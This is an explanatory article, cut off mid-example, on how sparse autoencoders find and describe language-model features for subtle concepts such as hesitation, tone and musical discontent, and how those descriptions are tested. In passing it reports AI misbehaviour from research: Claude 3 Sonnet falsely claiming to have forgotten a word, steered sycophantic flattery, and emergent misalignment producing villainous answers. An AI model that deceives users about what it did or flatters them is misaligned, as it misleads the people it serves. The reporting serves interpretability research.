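# Language-model features for subtle concepts: the evidence and its limits

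## What a feature is and where the two examples come from

Language models turn text into long lists of numbers and compute with them, and no engineer decides what any one number stands for. Since about 2023, researchers have tried to interpret these numbers with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds a model's internal activity from a few active units out of a very large set. Researchers call the units features. Most features are inactive on most text. A person or another language model reads the passages where a feature is active and writes a phrase describing what they have in common. The phrase is often plain, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge", but sometimes it names an attitude or a tone, which makes it much harder to check.

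Two much-quoted phrases of this harder kind come from a single paragraph of *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The essay was out by 24 April 2025, when the blogger Manton Reece (2025) quoted from it. In it, Amodei argues that people need to understand the inner workings of AI systems before those systems become overwhelmingly powerful. He gives a short history of the field, in which most single neurons, the basic units of a network, had turned out to be a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. Anthropic's researchers then used sparse autoencoders to find combinations of neurons that matched cleaner concepts. Amodei writes that these concepts were far subtler than those of a single-layer network, and he gives two examples: "literally or figuratively hedging or hesitating" and "genres of music that express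 discontent".

Amodei's main text gives no feature number, sample passage or test for either example, and none of the eleven footnotes mentions them. He also doesn't say which model they come from. Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model of 2024, is a natural guess, because a sentence or two later he writes that Anthropic found over 30 million features in it. Web searches for the two phrases turn up the essay, copies of it and summaries of it, but no earlier paper or public dashboard.

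In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and mapped the neighbours of a feature for inner conflict, including a region about emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt. Anthropic's brochure *Unlocking AI understanding* shows a map of the same theme and highlights the concept "hesitation detection". This is the closest published match for the hesitation example, though the wording differs and the brochure gives no feature number or test. Nothing as close has turned up for the music example.

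The silence is weak evidence against the features, though. Anthropic published a catalogue of features for Claude 3 Sonnet, but a commenter on the LessWrong page *i am the golden gate bridge* pointed out that it offers 1,000 randomly selected features from each training run. In the largest run, only about 12 million of the 34 million features fired in a long sample of text (Amodei's "over 30 million" includes those that never fired). Any given feature that fired therefore had roughly a 1 in 12,000 chance of being in the random sample. Amodei was writing for a general audience, and there is no special reason to think he made the examples up. But Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, so outsiders cannot look for his two features, and any judgement about them has to rely on what researchers have learned from published features of the same kind.

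### Two descriptions

Both phrases are descriptions, and an AI model may have written either one. Amodei mentions in the same passage that Anthropic uses an AI system to work out what features mean.

The wording of both examples is ambiguous. Literal hesitation might be a diver pausing on the board, and figurative hesitation a market that stalls. Literal hedging could be a fund buying options against a loss or a politician adding "perhaps", and a feature that fires on both would be stranger than a feature for caution in speech. The music phrase is easy to misread. It refers to genres that express discontent (punk and protest song are the obvious candidates, though Amodei lists none), not to listeners' discontent with a genre, so the feature should not fire when somebody complains that jazz is dull. The phrase also doesn't specify whether the feature fires on the name of a genre, on a review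 of a record or on the lyrics themselves.

Neuronpedia, a website with public pages for the features of many models, has examples of this slack. One feature of GPT-2 Small, an old and small language model, has two machine-written descriptions. GPT-3.5 described it as words containing the substring "umm", and GPT-4o-mini as expressions of hesitation or uncertainty. The feature should fire on "summit" if GPT-3.5 is right, and on "I'm really not sure I should" if GPT-4o-mini is. It is the same set of numbers under either description. Another GPT-2 feature is described both as "words relating to hesitation or hesitating" and, much more narrowly, as instances of the word "hesitate" and its variants. Neuronpedia also lists a feature described as "hedging language" in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, but nothing connects it to the one Amodei had in mind.

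Open models like these let outsiders check claims, and Neuronpedia now has sparse autoencoders for the Gemma, Qwen, Olmo and gpt-oss families. Anthropic is also still working on the method, and a June 2026 post in its *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes work on a new variant.

### Concepts as directions

A language model processes text in tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called the activation vector. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, this vector is a running total called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. Templeton and colleagues took their activation vectors from the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, partly because this took less computation than using the wider layers that feed into it, and partly because they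 expected the middle of the model to represent abstract concepts.

A list of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper, and a list of several thousand can be treated as an arrow in a space of several thousand dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts correspond to directions in that space, and the further a token's arrow extends in the direction for a concept such as hesitation, the more strongly the model represents that concept at that token.

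A space with a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions that are all at right angles to one another, and a model that can discuss punk, tax law and the London boroughs surely needs more. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are *almost* at right angles, which are enormously numerous in high-dimensional spaces. Each direction overlaps a little with many others, which causes interference, but the network can tolerate this as long as only a few concepts are present at once. That is roughly true of ordinary text, since most paragraphs contain no DNA sequences or Arabic, for example.

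If the hypothesis is right, single neurons are a poor place to look for concepts. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found one neuron in a very small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web-server requests and Korean text. They had also tried to prevent this kind of mixing by training models in which very few neurons could be active at a time, but it did not work. They explain why with a toy calculation, in which one neuron is either on or off and four equally common kinds of text are each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires on only one kind, the model predicts that kind's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on two kinds, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69.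 Because training reduces the loss, it favors the neuron that responds to two kinds of text, even without superposition.

So Bricken and colleagues left the model as it was and took its activation vectors apart afterwards.

### The autoencoder, with a small example

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into one number per feature:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

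Here $\mathbf{e}_i$ is a list of learned weights for feature $i$ and $b_i$ is a learned offset. ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. The decoder then builds an approximation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ of the original vector by adding up directions, each in proportion to its number:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

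The vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $\mathbf{b}$ is one more learned offset, and $F$ is the number of features, or dictionary size. Training adjusts all the weights, directions and offsets to make a loss small. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\,\right]$$

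where $\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}$ stands for the average over many activation vectors. The first term is the error in rebuilding the vector. The second puts a charge on activity, so that it pays to leave most features at zero, and $\lambda$ sets how high the charge is. The factor $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$, the length of the direction, closes a loophole: without it, training could shrink every $f_i$ and lengthen every $\mathbf{d}_i$ to match, which lowers the charge and changes nothing else. The product $f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$ is the feature strength. When all directions have length one, the strength is simply $f_i$.

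An invented example with two dimensions and three features shows how the parts work together. Feature 1 stands for hesitation and has direction (1, 0), feature 2 stands for legal contracts and has direction (0, 1), and feature 3 stands for Arabic script and has direction (−0.6, −0.8). All three directions have length one. The encoder weights equal the directions, every $b_i$ is −0.1, and $\mathbf{b}$ is zero. Suppose the model reads an English passage in which a lawyer hesitates over a contract clause, and the activation vector is (2, 1).

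- Feature 1: 2 − 0.1 = 1.9.
- Feature 2: 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.
- Feature 3: (−0.6 × 2) + (−0.8 × 1) − 0.1 = −2.1, which ReLU sets to zero.

The decoder adds 1.9 × (1, 0) and 0.9 × (0, 1) to get (1.9, 0.9), slightly short of the original (2, 1). With $\lambda$ at 0.2, the loss is 0.02 for the error plus 0.56 for the activity, or 0.58 in all. Setting the offsets to zero would rebuild the vector perfectly but raise the loss to 0.60. Because of the penalty on activity, the loss is lower when every activity is slightly understated.

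The same three features show both a benefit and a drawback of superposition. Plain Arabic text might give the vector (−1.2, −1.6). Feature 3 then has strength 1.9 and the other two are at zero, so three concepts can fit into two dimensions. But suppose the text is in Arabic and describes the lawyer dithering over the contract. If the three concepts contribute 2, 1 and 1 along their directions, the vector is (1.4, 0.2). Feature 3 comes out at −1.1, which is set to zero, so it is inactive even though the text is in Arabic. With thousands of dimensions, such collisions are milder but still occur.

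In this example, a person picked the directions to suit three concepts. In practice, training sets them by minimizing a loss that contains no term for concepts. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed one way this can go wrong. If a dictionary has fewer features than there are underlying concepts, and some of the concepts tend to occur together, the autoencoder merges parts of them into one feature. The researchers call this merging "hedging", a term unrelated to hesitation here, and think that both conditions almost certainly hold for real language models. Hesitation often occurs with politeness, doubt and bad news, so it seems like a natural candidate for merging.

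For that reason, it is safer to reserve "feature" for the unit in the autoencoder, although Amodei writes that Anthropic called the *concepts* features. Whether that unit matches a human concept then has to be shown. Bricken and colleagues took no position on the related question of whether models really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

### From Arabic script to subtle concepts

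The single-layer network in Amodei's comparison is presumably the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023. The part they examined had 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from it, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features, and looked most closely at a run with 4,096 features.

Their best-documented feature responds to Arabic script. To test it, they scored every token by how much more likely it is in Arabic-script text than in text at large. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. That share rose from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% at strengths above 5. In a random sample, the feature failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, but a different Arabic-script feature fired on those instances. When the researchers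 set the feature to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. No neuron matched the feature; the closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The researchers also trained a second model on the same data from a different random start and found a very similar feature, whose strengths had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the original.

This is about as good as evidence gets for a feature about Arabic script, but it depends on the script being easy to identify, which hesitation is not. Unicode, the standard numbering of characters, assigns Arabic script to fixed blocks, so a short program can check whether a token belongs to it. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that they had picked features that were easy to analyse in this way, and that a similar score for text about fantasy games would be difficult to define. The Golden Gate Bridge is nearly as easy to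 identify as a script, because texts about it mostly use its name, and a translator can supply the name in other languages.

A subtle concept, by contrast, has no fixed list of words. People recognise it by attitude, function or figurative sense. "She stood with her hand on the doorknob" can express hesitation without any word for it, while "please don't hesitate to call" uses the word without expressing hesitation. Amodei's first example fits this definition. His second fits less clearly, because genres have names and someone could list twenty angry ones. A feature that fired only on those twenty names would be detecting a list of words. To count as subtle, it would also have to fire on, say, a description of an angry record that doesn't name its genre.

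Amodei's comparison also changes more than one thing. The Arabic feature and the Claude 3 Sonnet features both came from sparse autoencoders, so the autoencoder alone cannot explain the step from shallow to subtle. Templeton and colleagues attributed the difference largely to the model. They called the one-layer network's knowledge of the world very shallow (one typical feature predicted biology nouns after "the" in biological text) and expected more depth from a much larger system. Anthropic gave the same explanation in its May 2024 announcement, which contrasted "rather superficial" features in the toy model with abstract ones in Sonnet. If Amodei describes the two examples correctly, they are evidence about what large models represent as much as about the tool for finding it.

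### What to ask of such a claim

Bricken and colleagues tried to establish five things about each feature they studied closely: that it fires only in the right context, fires whenever that context is present, has fitting effects on the model's output, is not just a neuron, and also appears in another model. For hesitation or musical discontent, unlike Arabic script, we also have to ask whether the concept is a real category and whether the feature is responding to a word that merely occurs alongside it. The results on the five points also differ for these concepts.

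1. Is the description right? People tend to name a feature after the passages where it fires most strongly. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reader's notes, warns that this gives a false sense of security, because most of the time the Golden Gate Bridge feature fires, the text has nothing to do with the bridge.

2. Does the feature fire only on the concept, and does it always do so? The share of its firings on which the concept is present is its specificity. The share of suitable texts on which it fires is its sensitivity. A feature can do well on one and badly on the other, and Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity the harder to measure, the more so the more abstract the feature.

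3. Does it follow words or meaning? "Perhaps", "um" and "I guess" are lexical cues for hesitation, words that tend to accompany it. A feature that fires on the cues alone would look excellent on most samples of hesitant text and would fail on the hand on the doorknob.

4. Does the model use it? An autoencoder learns from activation vectors and never sees what the model does next, so a feature could in principle reflect a pattern in the text that plays no part in the output. The usual check is steering, which means setting the feature's strength by hand and watching what the model writes.

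5. Does it recur? A second autoencoder, with another dictionary size or another seed (the number that fixes its random starting weights), may or may not produce the same feature. If it doesn't, the first feature may owe more to the training run than to the model.

6. Is it a category that people share? Two readers could go through the same hundred passages and disagree about which ones hesitate, or about whether the blues expresses discontent or consoles people for it. Where they disagree a lot, even a perfectly regular feature has no agreed concept to match.

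## Published features for abstract concepts and what was tested for each

The richest published collection of features for abstract concepts still comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in March 2024. Templeton and colleagues described the collection that May and posted a preprint version two years later, when the model was long obsolete. The collection does not describe current Claude models, but later researchers adopted their method of describing a feature from the passages that activate it most strongly and then steering the model with it.

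### Three dictionaries for one layer

The three sparse autoencoders work on the same middle layer and have 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the rebuilt vectors captured at least 65% of the variance (how widely the vectors spread around their average) of the originals. The features therefore missed up to 35% of the variance, and nobody knows how much of the model's handling of tone was in the part they missed.

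The autoencoders were trained on text similar to the model's pretraining data, with no conversations between users and the assistant. The published sample passages come from public collections of web text. Many look like film subtitles or comments on the forum Hacker News, so the samples mostly show attitudes as screenwriters and programmers write them.

The researchers searched among millions of features, usually by writing a prompt about a concept and looking at which features fired most strongly on it, or by comparing several prompts that contained the concept with several that didn't. They also looked up the neighbours of features they had already found. A feature found this way is bound to fit the prompts that led to it, so the evidence for it has to come from other text. Claude 3 Opus graded around 1,000 firings for each of four named features, including the one for the Golden Gate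 Bridge, but the researchers had picked those four because they were straightforward. For the abstract features, the researchers gave sample passages and, in some cases, ran tests by hand. According to the preprint's abstract, rigorous methods for judging whether features capture the model's computations are lacking.

### Errors in code

Templeton and colleagues took their first abstract example from programming, where correctness can be defined precisely. They gave the model a short Python function meant to add two numbers, "left" and "right", with the second name misspelled as "rihgt". One feature in the smallest dictionary fired almost continuously on the misspelled name.

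The feature also fired on the same mistake in C and in Scheme, a language that looks very different from Python, so it was not specific to Python. It did not fire on the misspelling "rihgt" in an English sentence with walking directions, which suggests it was not a general detector for typing errors. It did fire on code errors without any misspelling, such as a division by zero and a function call with −1 as the number of times to repeat a word. In ordinary text from the collection, it also fired on code that wrote to an invalid memory address, added a string to a number or asserted that 1 equals 2.

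These trials add a lot to the sample passages because "1 / 0" contains no words that describe a failure. Several of the strongest passages contain names such as "thisFunctionCrashes" and "notAValidPythonModule", so a reader who saw only those could reasonably suspect that the feature responds to such words.

The researchers then steered with the feature. They took a correct version of the adding function, called it with 1 and 2, and held the feature at three times its maximum strength on the training data. The model continued with a false error message that Python cannot add two integers. In the opposite trial, they kept the misspelling and held the feature at minus five times its maximum. The unsteered model had correctly predicted an error message, but the steered model gave 3, the answer the function would return without the bug. When they added one more input marker to the end of the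 prompt, the steered model rewrote the function without the bug, although they warn that this result depends on the details of the prompt.

The evidence for this feature is more varied than for any other abstract-concept feature in the collection, but it comes from a small number of hand-picked cases. The researchers didn't count how many bugs the feature misses, and they suspect that many other features represent other kinds of error. People who disagree about whether a line of code contains a bug can often run it to find out, but they have no comparable way to settle whether a character in a novel is hesitating.

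Another feature in the study, which fires on the names of functions that add numbers, comes even closer to separating meaning from words. It fires on "bar" when the code defines "bar" as addition, but not when the code defines it as multiplication. If "bar" only passes its numbers on to another function, the feature fires when that other function adds. The name is the same in all these cases, so the feature has to depend on what the function does. When the researchers raised the feature to five times its maximum activation on code that multiplies 1 by 2, the model gave the output as 3 and explained that the function returns a sum. So features in this model can depend on function rather than wording, at least in code, where function has an exact definition.

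### Inner conflict and immunity

The feature for inner conflict is the best-documented one related to Amodei's example of hesitation. The passages that activate it most strongly include descriptions of people in a "terrible quandary", someone who is "so torn" and a programmer who feels "conflicted" about a lawsuit. All of these passages name the conflict outright, so they don't show whether the feature would activate on a description of a woman who walks up to a door, turns round and walks up to it again.

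Templeton and colleagues mapped the feature's neighbours by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles. One region concerns balancing trade-offs and sits near another about opposing principles and legal conflict. Both are relatively far from the region about reluctance and guilt. There are no clear borders between the regions. If the hesitation feature came from this neighbourhood, its description could easily have shifted towards any of these themes, and "hedging" would suit the region about trade-offs better than the one about guilt.

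Researchers also tested the inner-conflict feature by steering. They asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word. A transformer can't delete something from its own input, yet the model normally claimed to have complied. The inner-conflict feature was active just before the answer, and when the researchers raised it to twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. Raising a feature for openness and honesty was also enough to produce an accurate answer. The trial shows that the inner-conflict feature affects what the model writes, but not whether raising it makes the model sound torn, as the description would suggest.

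The word "immunity" has two well-separated senses. The map shows clusters for weakened immune systems, particular diseases, antibodies and vaccines around a feature for immunology. A cluster for legal and social immunity is well apart from these, though in the same neighbourhood. Amodei's feature, by contrast, reportedly covers both literal and figurative hesitation.

This doesn't count much against his example. Legal immunity isn't a figure of speech (in English it is the older sense of the word), and a diplomat's immunity has little in common with a vaccinated child's beyond protection from something. A market that hesitates and a diver who hesitates have more in common. The same collection also has features that cover quite different things. One fires on discussions of software backdoors and on pictures of hidden cameras, and the feature for transit infrastructure covers ferries, tunnels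 and wormholes. Larger dictionaries also tend to split broad features into narrower ones, so whether two senses share a feature may depend partly on dictionary size. Given the immunity map, one would still need to rule out that hesitation has two neighbouring features, one for each sense, with a description that was accurate for only one of them.

Pictures of features can mislead about whether a feature represents an abstract concept or a more literal one. The announcement of Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of autoencoders for the open Gemma 2 models, illustrates a feature for idioms with the sentence "The storm was so bad, it was raining cats & dogs all night", in which "cats" and "dogs" are highlighted. A feature for pets would produce the same highlights in this sentence.

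### Praise, flattery and sarcasm

Tone is harder to identify than a dilemma because the same words can express opposite attitudes. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for sycophantic praise, whose samples include "Your wisdom is unquestionable" and a courtier's reply to "your Czarness". They also found a feature for sarcastic praise, which fires on forum comments telling someone his massive intellect is wasted there and on the remark that a person's brain is so big it sticks out of his ears.

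The published trials include steering only with the sycophantic feature. In the prompt, a user claims to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". The unsteered model politely points out that the saying is old. With the feature set to five times its maximum, the model calls the user an unmatched genius and predicts that the saying will go down in history. The steered response closely fits the feature's description, and the prompt contains no flattery that the model could have continued.

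The published evidence on these two features doesn't quite show that the model distinguishes flattery from mockery. The sycophantic feature comes from the dictionary with 1 million features and the sarcastic one from the dictionary with 34 million, and the study reports no trial of both on the same sentences. A simple trial would put a line such as "your talent is wasted here" into both a kind manager's farewell letter and a forum quarrel. If the sarcastic feature fired on both, it would be tracking the wording rather than the sarcasm.

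An appendix lists many more features, some of them at least as subtle as Amodei's. They include "Understanding a hidden or double meaning", suddenly feeling uneasy about a situation, and things that seem benign but are dangerous underneath. Claude wrote most of these descriptions. The features come with sample passages, but the study reports no tests for the great majority of them. Some features are also described differently in the main text and the appendix. The main text calls one feature "Treacherous turns", while the appendix calls it "People exposing their true goals after a triggering event". Its samples include websites that introduce advertising once they dominate a market, which fits the appendix description better.

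### Hedging features in public models

Quite a few features on Neuronpedia have descriptions close to Amodei's first example, but they are less impressive on inspection.

Neuronpedia lists one feature of Llama 3.1 8B as "hedging or uncertain language". It is active on 0.005% of tokens, or one in 20,000. The word "may" alone is far more common than that in ordinary English, and hedging also includes "perhaps", "it seems" and many other expressions, so even if the description is correct, the feature covers only a small part of hedging. Neuronpedia also shows which tokens the feature's direction would make more likely if it fed straight into the model's output. For this feature, they are fragments such as "ools" and "ULL". This is weak evidence against the description, because the feature is halfway through the model and later layers transform its contribution.

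GPT-4o-mini described one feature of Gemma 2 9B as "phrases suggestive of hesitation or indecision", while Claude Haiku 4.5 described it as contractions with apostrophes, such as "don't" and "I've". Both descriptions could fit the same passages, since hesitant writing is often informal and full of contractions. But the second is much easier to check, and it would make the apparent hesitation a by-product of style. The feature's list of promoted tokens on Neuronpedia supports neither description. Several spellings of "Medium" are at the top, and "guessing" is among the tokens that the feature makes less likely.

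The most convincing candidate is a feature in Gemma 3 27B described as "hesitation and uncertainty". It comes from Gemma Scope 2, a newer collection that Google DeepMind (2025) released in December 2025. The token it promotes most is "idk" ("I don't know"), followed by an Arabic word for "pardon". This looks like a link across languages, although the rest of the list has no clear pattern. Neuronpedia lists no scores for the description, but visitors to the same page can enter their own sentences and steer the model, so a reader could test the example of the hand on the doorknob in a few minutes.

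Other descriptions cover either hesitant actions or hesitant speech. Neuronpedia lists a feature of the older Gemma 2B for "hesitation or avoidance in taking certain actions", a description it attributes to GPT-3.5, and a feature of Gemma 2 2B for "phrases related to hesitation and uncertainty". Amodei's phrase "literally or figuratively" would require one feature to cover both, and none of these public features has a description that does.

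### Music, protest and anger

Published features cover the parts of the second example separately, but none covers the combination. Neuronpedia describes a feature in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B as "mentions of protest songs and their cultural significance", and one in an earlier layer as firing on punk and hardcore bands. The protest song description comes closest to discontent. But both descriptions name a kind of music that people can find by searching for its usual words.

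A feature that combines heavy metal with hip-hop is more suggestive. These genres sound very different, but a critic could well say that both express discontent. The feature's two descriptions on Neuronpedia mention genres and bands, but not discontent, and the tokens it promotes ("genre", "lyrics", "aesthetics", "sensibilities") seem like words from a record review. A similar feature on Neuronpedia covers heavy metal, rock and punk.

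Someone who looked at such a feature with discontent in mind might describe it almost exactly as Amodei does, while someone else might write "loud music that young men like". Both descriptions would fit the passages that activate it most strongly. Testing the feature on music that fits only one description would help tell them apart. Examples are quiet protest folk, which expresses discontent, and loud party metal with no grievance in it. I found no published test of this kind for any music feature.

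There are also features for anger itself. Neuronpedia describes one as both "instances of anger or frustration" and "words related to anger". Its promoted tokens include "outburst", "mobs", "streak" and "Birds", which can be read as words that follow "angry" (*Angry Birds* is a video game). On that reading, the feature helps the model predict the word after "angry", and "words related to anger" is the safer description.

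### Personas, voices and moods

A persona is more diffuse than a word or a genre because it affects everything a speaker says. Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature that fired strongly on conversations with an assistant. Holding it at minus twice its maximum activation made the model stop sounding like an assistant and answer questions more like a human.

In 2025, researchers studying emergent misalignment reported persona features in open models. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on one narrow bad habit, such as giving bad medical advice, to misbehave in unrelated conversations. The researchers averaged the model's activation vectors before and after the bad training, subtracted one average from the other, and then looked for sparse autoencoder features whose directions resembled the difference. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of these features fires on prompts that ask the assistant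 to play an evil character, and raising it makes the model respond as a gleeful villain. Qwen2.5 7B has one for fictional villains and another for sarcastic phrases. Setting ten such features to zero in each model reduced the rate of misaligned answers but did not eliminate them.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) gives more reason for care about descriptions of tone. It examines how small models answer questions such as what fascinates them. The answers share a narrow style and a stock vocabulary. To find features behind this style, the researchers compared answers that used the vocabulary with answers that didn't, and with instructions for cooking and changing tyres. One feature of Qwen3 1.7B fired on disclaimers about being an AI, and the researchers described it as a feature for those disclaimers.

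On questions about its identity, the unsteered model gave such a disclaimer in 87.5% of answers. Steering the feature upwards should have raised that rate, but at a steering strength about a third the length of a typical activation vector, the model started to speak as a contemplative philosopher, and at twice that strength the disclaimers disappeared. Only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent. The result was cleaner in Gemma 2 2B, where lowering a similar feature replaced the disclaimers with a collective "we". In both cases, the feature's description came from passages where it fires most strongly, and nothing in those passages suggested how steering would change the model's voice. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also screened the 50 top-ranked features of Qwen and found no further coherent switch, so this effect may be uncommon, though much of the steering range in that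 model produced degraded text.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) released a collection for the Qwen3 chat models and tested steering on refusal, a simpler behaviour. On one set of prompts, Qwen3 4B refused 3.2% of the time without steering, 3.1% with a random feature and 51.6% with the chosen one. The comparison with a random feature rules out the possibility that any disturbance would have made the model refuse. Steering studies of tone would benefit from the same check, which many of the trials on Claude 3 Sonnet do not report.

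The most systematic attempt to find features for moods in prose is *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues, 2026), from a company that trains models to write novels. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 82,944 features on their own model, a version of Ministral 3 14B retrained on about 6,000 public-domain books. A language model read 3,600 generated samples and proposed recurring patterns, which the researchers condensed into 1,632 labels. The language model then marked the words where each label applied, and the researchers looked for features that fired on those words. They renamed these candidates based on the passages where they fired, and ended up with six features.

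For each of the six, they measured how much removing the feature reduced the model's preference for a fitting next word over an unfitting one, such as "conflict" over "peace". The feature for high-stakes conflict scored +0.847 on average over 24 stretches of text, with 79% in the expected direction. The scale is logarithmic, so removing the feature divided the odds of the fitting word by about 2.3. A feature for immediate threats scored +0.527. At the low end, a feature for secret or uncanny investigation scored +0.018 over 32 stretches, with only 44% in the expected direction, which is no better than chance. It increased the model's preference for "secret" over "ordinary" but reduced its preference for "conspiracy" over "romance".

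When features scored weakly, Zierstek and colleagues gave them more modest descriptions, which is good practice. They described one group of features that might have been labelled "strategy" or "survival" as a generic mode of explanatory paragraphs, with a score of +0.016. However, their method tests for high-stakes conflict using the words "conflict", "danger" and "threat", so a feature that merely promoted alarming vocabulary could score very well.

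Speech avoids part of that difficulty, because a voice can sound sad while reading neutral text. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) steered emotion in a model that turns text into audio, and in one comparison steering raised the average pitch by about 23 hertz. At high strength, steering with sparse features caused fewer word errors than dense steering, which pushes the model as a whole without picking out individual features. These results concern how an emotion sounds, so they provide little evidence about how a text model represents one in writing.

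### The tests side by side

The only clear counterexample tests in this group involve code. In the table, "sample texts" means somebody read or generated text where the feature fires, and "scored firings" means a person or a model graded how well the description fits those firings. A dash means no published result was found.

| Description | Model | Sample texts | Scored firings | Counterexamples | Steering |
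|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in code | Claude 3 Sonnet | yes | – | same typo in English prose | up and down |
| Functions that add numbers | Claude 3 Sonnet | yes | – | functions that multiply | up |
| Internal conflicts and dilemmas | Claude 3 Sonnet | yes | – | – | up |
| Sycophantic praise | Claude 3 Sonnet | yes | – | – | up |
| Sarcastic praise | Claude 3 Sonnet | yes | – | – | – |
| Understanding a hidden or double meaning | Claude 3 Sonnet | yes | – | – | – |
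| Hedging or uncertain language | Llama 3.1 8B | yes | – | – | – |
| Hesitation or indecision (or contractions) | Gemma 2 9B | yes | – | – | – |
| Hesitation and uncertainty | Gemma 3 27B | yes | – | – | – |
| Protest songs | Llama 3.1 8B | yes | – | – | – |
| Punk and hardcore bands | Llama 3.1 8B | yes | – | – | – |
| Sarcastic phrases | Qwen2.5 7B | yes | – | – | removed with nine others |
| Disclaimers about being an AI | Qwen3 1.7B | yes | – | recipes and repairs, but only to find the feature | up and down |
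| Refusal | Qwen3 4B | – | – | – | up, with a random feature for comparison |
| High-stakes conflict | Ministral 3 14B, retrained on novels | yes | marked by a language model, but only to find the feature | – | removal, on pairs of words |
| Secret or uncanny investigation | Ministral 3 14B, retrained on novels | yes | marked by a language model, but only to find the feature | – | removal, on pairs of words |
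| Emotions in speech | a text-to-speech model | – | – | – | up and down |

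## Writing a description of a feature and scoring it

Nobody can read all the passages on which millions of features fire, so language models write nearly all the descriptions. The usual procedure dates from 2023, when OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 describe neurons of GPT-2 and then predict, from each description alone, when the neuron would fire. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built an open version for sparse autoencoders in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), and Neuronpedia runs a variant of their software.

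They first ran Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they then gave Llama 3.1 70B 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and asked for a short phrase describing the pattern. This costs about $200 per million features. Finally, a model given the phrase, but not the strengths, had to predict where the feature fired in other passages.

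Two details matter for subtle concepts. A passage of 32 tokens is about two dozen words, which is too short to show hesitation that builds up over a page. Paulo and colleagues expected their method to describe such long-range features poorly. The model is also instructed not to list several possible interpretations, so if a second description fits the passages equally well, people who look up the feature won't see it.

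### What a score of 0.9 means

There are three main ways to score a description. In detection, the scoring model uses the description to predict which whole passages make the feature fire. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model predicts whether they are the ones on which the feature fires. In simulation, the oldest method, the model predicts how strongly the feature fires on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real strengths. Simulation costs at least five times as much as the other two. Paulo and colleagues also tried using the description as a search query, and measuring whether it helped a language model predict the passages on which the feature fires, but these scores agreed less well with human ratings.

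A simulation score of 0.9 means that the predictions account for 81% of the variance in strength. For detection and fuzzing, the score is usually an accuracy on equal numbers of active and inactive passages:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of active passages accepted} + \text{share of inactive passages rejected})$$

Guessing gives a score of 0.5. Paulo and colleagues measured a median of 0.51 for random descriptions and about 0.55 for an untrained autoencoder. With trained autoencoders, the median was about 0.75 and roughly a quarter of features scored above 0.85, so 0.9 is a good score by the field's standards.

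But the score is less informative than it seems about ordinary text, where a feature is usually inactive. Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 100,000 passages. With one description, the scoring model accepts 80 of the active passages and none of the inactive ones. With another, it accepts all 100 active passages but also 20% of the inactive ones, or 19,980 passages. Both descriptions score 0.9, but the feature is active on every passage accepted with the first and on only about one in 200 of those accepted with the second.

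A description's score also depends on the scoring method. One description of a Gemma 2 9B feature, beginning "verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. The scoring model could match marked words such as "is needed" to the description in fuzzing, but without the marks, the description fitted almost any sentence. Similarly, "expressions of hesitation" could score well on fuzzing because a mark on "maybe" looks right wherever the word occurs.

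### Six texts, three descriptions

An invented example shows how far a set of samples can leave the description open. Suppose a feature fires most strongly on these six texts:

1. "Maybe I'll sign tomorrow," she said, and put the pen down again.
2. He raised his hand to knock, thought maybe not, and let it drop.
3. The pony slowed at the fence. Maybe it would jump, maybe it wouldn't.
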